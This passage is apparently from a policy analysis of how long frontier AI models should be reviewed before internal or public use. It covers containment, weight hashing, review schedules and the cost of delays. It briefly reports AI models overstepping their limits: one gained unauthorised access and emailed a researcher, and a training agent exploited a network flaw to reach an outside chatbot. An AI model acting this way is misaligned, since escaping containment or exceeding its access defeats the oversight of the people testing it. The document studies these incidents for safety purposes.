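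The breach supports Hobbhahn's view more than a waiting period. It happened during a safety test, which annawang's scheme would allow from the first day and Anthropic's 14-day commitment doesn't restrict. A wait is more relevant to incidents in ordinary internal use. Booth mentions one that Anthropic disclosed in April, in which a researcher received an email from Mythos and the company realised that the model had gained unauthorised access. Assessors might have found that behaviour during a wait, but only if they had tested for it.

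Developers need stronger containment for the tests themselves. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Booth that an environment connected to a download service was never truly sealed. Nuclear plants, which Khlaaf used to audit, often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A safety review has to cover both the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage. The table follows the Japanese report.

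| Stage | Who uses the model, and where | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff, with access to the internet, Slack, source code and internal systems | Alignment, filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public and other organisations | Alignment, filters and investigation of misuse |

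OpenAI regards internal deployment as a major change in risk because the model can then act directly on the company's own systems. Before deploying a model internally, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get around safety restrictions and how easily people can monitor it. Some of these tests replay records of earlier coding work by its staff. Outside testing of the most capable models is one of the checks before public release, so outsiders may first test a model after staff have started using it. Embedded assessors, like those in OpenAI's November pilot, could start earlier.

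These reviews also don't cover the research stage, which relies on containment and monitoring instead. On 20 September, an agent in training used a flaw in the network set-up to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the run took two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. On 28 September, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. This would give reviewers a checkpoint during training.

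Holding back internal use has a drawback for assessors as well as developers, because staff use provides evidence, as it did for Mythos 5.1. A limited trial with a few closely monitored staff could preserve some of that evidence, but under annawang's scheme, the trial would have to count as safety testing.

### Which checkpoint did the assessors test?

A review applies to a particular version of a model, and assessors can lose track of which version they have. METR, for example, had the final checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for days before learning that it was final. The fingerprint in annawang's scheme, called a hash, is meant to settle this:

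1. The developer runs a standard calculation on the file of weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The result is a short string of characters.
2. The auditor records the string and the date, which starts the clock. The string doesn't reveal the weights.
3. The assessors test a copy with the same hash.
4. When the model goes into use, someone calculates the hash again from the copy in use and compares it with the record.

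With a secure hash function, changing a single weight gives a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file that produces the same string. If two files' strings match, their weights are the same. Assessors who can reach the model only over the internet can't compute the string themselves, so they need access to the developer's servers or some other proof of which file is running.

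A hash can't show that two versions of a model are similar. If the developer trains the model for one more hour, or compresses the weights to make it cheaper to run, the hash changes as completely as it would for a new model. A rule that requires matching hashes therefore restarts the review window after every small repair. A looser rule accepts similar versions, but somebody has to compare their behaviour to decide whether they are similar enough.

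The same weights can also behave differently in different software. A new scaffold nearly doubled Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench, but the model's hash would have stayed the same. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* therefore proposes that developers also register scaffolds and everything else they use to run a model or draw out its abilities. Its example rules would require approval for an AI system, including its software, even for purely internal use.

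If the hashes don't match, the auditor still has to find out why. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, which discusses agreements between countries, points out that the cause could be cheating, a random hardware error or a bug in the checking software. If auditors excuse every mismatch as a fault, a developer can hide a swapped model, but if they treat every fault as cheating, false alarms will soon undermine the system. The article recommends testing the system in advance to learn which false alarms are common and what causes them.

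## What minimum review window do the slow parts imply?

A thorough review takes about six weeks without a new human uplift trial. With an eight-week trial, it takes 13 weeks if the trial is fully prepared beforehand and 39 weeks if no preparation has been done. Many of the durations behind these totals are assumptions, so the schedules below also show the effect of changing one.

All three schedules assume that assessors get the final model on a Monday, work five days a week and don't run into a cap on requests. They also assume that the threat model, automated tests, contracts and safeguards are ready.

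### Six weeks without a human trial

| Step | Working days | Can start after | Ends on working day | Basis for the duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests and elicitation | 15 | the model arrives | 15 | Assumption: five rounds of three days |
| Long agent tests | 10 | elicitation | 25 | METR's "one to two weeks", upper end; assumes no run lasts over three days |
| Expert red-teaming, one repair and retest | 12 | the model arrives | 12 | Assumption: five specialists and a five-day repair |
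| Written judgement and decision | 5 | all of the above | 30 | Assumption |

The agent tests wait for elicitation because assessors should run them with the best set-up they have found. The specialists can start at once, because they attack safeguards that the developer built in advance. If E, A, R and J are the durations of elicitation, agent tests, red-teaming and judgement, the total is

T = max(E + A, R) + J

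This gives 30 working days, so a review that starts on a Monday ends on the Friday of the sixth week, calendar day 40. Elicitation, the agent tests and the judgement set the length. Red-teaming could take 13 days longer without delaying anything.

| Change to one duration | Total working days |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| Three rounds of elicitation instead of five | 24 |
| Elicitation on machines ten times as fast | 25.5 |
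| The retest turns up one more flaw (nine more days) | 30 |
| Retests turn up two more flaws | 35 |
| Agents will work unattended for 30 days | 49 |

The last change affects the review's length most. Runs of 30 calendar days take up 22 working days instead of three, which extends the review to almost ten weeks. A developer that stops every agent after three days avoids this.

METR's work on GPT-5 suggests that a team can go faster. METR completed its test runs and checking in 17 weekdays. Adding five days for the judgement brings the total to 22. But METR was not testing safeguards against misuse, and it later removed seven faulty tasks. Agents also work on longer tasks now than in 2025.

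### Thirteen weeks or 39 with a trial

The next table adds the other tests and the decision to the earlier schedules for an uplift trial. The other tests run alongside the trial. All the durations except the eight weeks of sessions are assumptions.

| Step | Weeks | Prepared, ends in week | Unprepared, ends in week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design, pilot, approvals, recruitment, training | 27 | Done | 27 |
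| Set up and check the model | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sessions | 8 | 9 | 35 |
| Scoring and analysis | 2 | 11 | 37 |
| Security review and report | 1 | 12 | 38 |
| All the other tests | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Written judgement and decision | 1 | 13 | 39 |

In the prepared case, the trial determines how long the review takes, and the sessions are its longest step. The other tests could take seven weeks longer without delaying the decision. That is enough time for red-teamers to find and repair five more flaws, or for assessors to run agents for 30 days.

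Any delay to the trial delays the decision by the same amount. If the team needs four weeks to start the trial instead of one, the total is 16 weeks. If assessors finish elicitation first, so that the novices get the best set-up, the total is 15 weeks. Leaders save a week if they decide based on the main result while the security review is still under way. Cutting the sessions from eight weeks to four saves four weeks, but the trial may then need twice as many people.

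If the developer has not prepared a trial in advance, preparation takes 27 of the 39 weeks, and a second eight-week pilot would bring the total to 47. Almost none of this preparation depends on the new model, so a rule that allowed 39 weeks for every review would mostly give developers time for work they could have done earlier. Requiring them to keep a trial ready would make the review shorter.

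### Which windows are long enough?

In the table, the last five working days of each window are for the judgement. The working-day counts are for windows that start on a Monday.

| Window | Working days | Left for testing | Long enough for | Too short for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 10 | 5 | One round of elicitation; finding and confirming an easy jailbreak | Repairing the jailbreak and retesting |
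| 20 business days | 20 | 15 | Five rounds of elicitation; red-teaming with one repair | Long agent tests with the final set-up |
| 30 days | 22 | 17 | The same | The same |
| 60 days | 44 | 39 | The whole review without a trial | A trial; 30-day agent runs |
| 90 days | 65 | 60 | A prepared trial; 30-day agent runs | An unprepared trial |

A window of 30 calendar days has only two more working days than one of 20 business days. The EU's 20 days are a minimum for the evaluators' own work, so time for the judgement may be added. In that case, evaluators could also do half of the long agent tests.

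A 60-day wait is long enough for everything except an eight-week trial, since the sessions in Active Site's trial alone spanned 58 days. A 90-day wait is just long enough for a trial if nothing goes wrong, because the prepared schedule ends on day 89. If the clock starts when training ends and assessors get the model ten days later, the trial no longer fits into 90 days, but a review without a trial still fits into 60.

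The waits of 14 days and of 60 to 90 days apply to using a model for research on more capable models, not to its release. They give assessors time only if the developer hands over the model at the start of the wait and somebody uses the results.

### Harms that take months to appear

A study of long-term use, like the uplift trial, needs one week to set up the model and four for scoring, reporting and deciding. A 90-day window therefore leaves eight weeks for people to use the model. That may be enough to detect a harm that builds up steadily from the first day. In the earlier example, where emotional health falls by 0.002 standard deviations a day, researchers could detect the eight-week effect with about 1,250 people per group. But they could not detect a harm that begins in the fourth month, however many people they recruited.

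Extending the review window doesn't solve the problem, because measuring the effects of a year of use takes more than a year. If the length of tasks that models can handle keeps doubling every 3.6 months, as it has recently, the newest models could by then handle tasks ten times as long as the tested model can, and few people would still be using the tested model. Harms that are both slow and rare are even harder to study before release, because a comparison that needs 37,000 users per group for several months is itself a sizeable release.

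No realistic review before launch is long enough to reveal slow harms, so a developer has to look for them during a staged release and afterwards. If the developer couldn't reverse a slow harm after finding it, it needs to limit the use that could cause the harm, because a longer review before launch wouldn't help either.

### A fixed number of days or a list of evidence?

A wait can end on a date or when assessors have the evidence they need. annawang lists both as options and prefers the date.

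Suppose each retest of the safeguards has a one-in-three chance of revealing another flaw, and each extra flaw adds nine working days to the red-teaming. In the schedule without a human trial, the first extra flaw causes no delay, the second brings the total to 35 working days, and the third brings it to 44.

| Further flaws | Chance | Working days needed |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | 89% | 30 |
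| Two | 7% | 35 |
| Three | 2% | 44 |
| Four or more | 1% | 53 or more |

A fixed window of 30 working days would end with unfinished repairs in one review out of nine. A fixed window of 60 calendar days (44 working days) would be long enough for 99% of reviews, but most would finish almost three weeks before the window closed. If each review ended once the evidence was complete, reviews would take 31 working days on average, and every repair would be tested.

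On these numbers the evidence-based rule is clearly better, but the case against it is that people apply it under pressure. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises rules that require a company to convince auditors its model is safe before deploying it. Westover argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe, so auditors would have to rely on judgement, and companies would push them to approve. Regulators might also treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety. Developers would have a reason to avoid tests in which a model might behave badly, since a bad result would prolong the wait. The rule could also hold a model back for too long. Westover prefers a blunt limit for now, such as barring models from AI research until they are six months old.

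The objection is strongest when the standard is a convincing argument. It is weaker when the rule requires countable results, such as 15 expert-days of clean retesting after the last repair, or 30 clean agent runs of the permitted length. Auditors can check those without deciding whether the model is safe. But these results show little more than that the work was done, since 30 clean runs cannot rule out serious misbehaviour in up to 10% of runs.

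A fixed lag has a different weakness, which is that nobody has to test anything while it runs. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) defines a lag of X months as a rule that developers may use a model for AI research only if it is at least X months old or no more capable than a model that old. The lack of required testing doesn't matter if the aim is to slow AI progress, but if the aim is a review, the developer can let the time pass and learn nothing.

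The two ways of ending a review work better together. A fixed minimum protects assessors from pressure to finish early, and a short list of countable results keeps the review open if the work is incomplete. Amodei's proposal allows for this, because a qualified agency could substantially extend the 60 to 90 days. Lawmakers would still have to specify what happens if the agency does nothing. If use of the model then begins automatically, the combined rule works no better than the fixed minimum alone.

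### How much does a wait slow AI progress?

Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait before each new model can do AI research would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days. A 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. They added the waits to the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI takeoff, the period when AI speeds up its own development. The delay is modest because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly less capable than the one waiting. Gould and Bostock conclude that the wait would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei had argued could greatly reduce the risk.

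A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Häggström supposes that six more generations of models are to come. If each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast (an invented figure), researchers who wait 60 days for it do work that would have taken 40 days with it, so they lose 20 days. Over six generations they lose 120 days, although the waits total 360 days. With a 14-day wait, the total loss is 28 days.

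Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives separate estimates for two milestones on the way.

| Wait | Delay until AI matches the best human AI researchers | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

For the longer wait, Lifland assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. The figures are medians of wide distributions. They come from the AI Futures Project's own modelling, so their agreement with Gould and Bostock is not independent support.

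Small changes to such a model can shift its forecast far more than the wait does. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, built a variant in which AI improves more slowly at judging whether a research result will hold up in real use. That one change moved the forecast for Lifland's second milestone from June 2027 to February 2029, a 20-month shift that is about five times the delay Gould and Bostock attribute to the wait. The estimates are still useful for comparing a 14-day wait with a 60-day one, since both would use the same assumptions.

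### Delayed benefits and rivals who don't wait

People disagree about whether a 126-day delay would be harmful. Those who worry most about AI want a longer delay, while those who expect large benefits point to what people would lose in the meantime. About 170,000 people die every day. If advanced AI would eventually prevent 1% of those deaths, postponing that benefit by 126 days would mean about 214,000 more deaths. The delay would be worth it if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by about 0.003 percentage points. Both figures are crude, and a delay in which nobody tests anything may not lower the chance by even that much.

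Holding back only the public release has more immediate drawbacks. In a post, the AI Futures Project points out that Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos on 24 February 2026 and that the public still didn't have it four months later. In that time, selected partners could use it through Anthropic's Project Glasswing, but most organisations couldn't use it to defend their own systems. The author guesses that such limited access misses most of the benefits of a public release, but accepts that a delay probably reduces misuse in the short term when a model is the first to pose a real risk of catastrophe.

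Developers who wait for a review could lose ground to competitors who don't. A law that binds every developer would mostly prevent this within the United States, whereas Anthropic's 14-day commitment binds only Anthropic. China is the harder case. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) argues that the United States can slow down without losing its lead because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, which lets it run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. That advantage would shrink if export controls failed, and it would matter less if China pooled its computers and American companies could not. Amodei also thinks the American lead leaves room for reasonable precautions, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz 2026).

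Westover estimates that lead at several months, so a delay of about four months could use up much of it. The loss would probably be smaller, though. The AI Futures Project notes that Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models and could steal the models, so slower American progress would slow Chinese progress too. A review window of 60 or 90 days therefore seems to fit within the lead on these estimates. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the lead allows without an international agreement.

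### Results that date quickly

A slow review also loses value because models improve while it is under way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the main measurement behind the estimate, a combined index of benchmark scores, gives 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

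METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, and that it may not hold for messier work. Outsiders can't fully check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers go faster.

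If the pace has doubled, a 13-week-old result is now as far behind the newest models as a 26-week-old result used to be. With METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, the equivalent is 17 to 39 weeks. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of the tasks that the best models can handle grows by a factor of 1.3 during a six-week review, 1.8 over 13 weeks and 5.6 over 39 weeks.

METR's own investigation was slow work of this kind. A team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks reading internal data and interviewing about 15 people, and published a week later. That would not have fitted into a 60-day wait, but it didn't need to, because the question was about the company's pace and not about one model. Timing mattered more for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15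 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It published this on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July and later than any of the windows compared here would have ended.

In the extreme case, if a team started an unprepared uplift trial on 7 December 2026, its review would end on 3 September 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.
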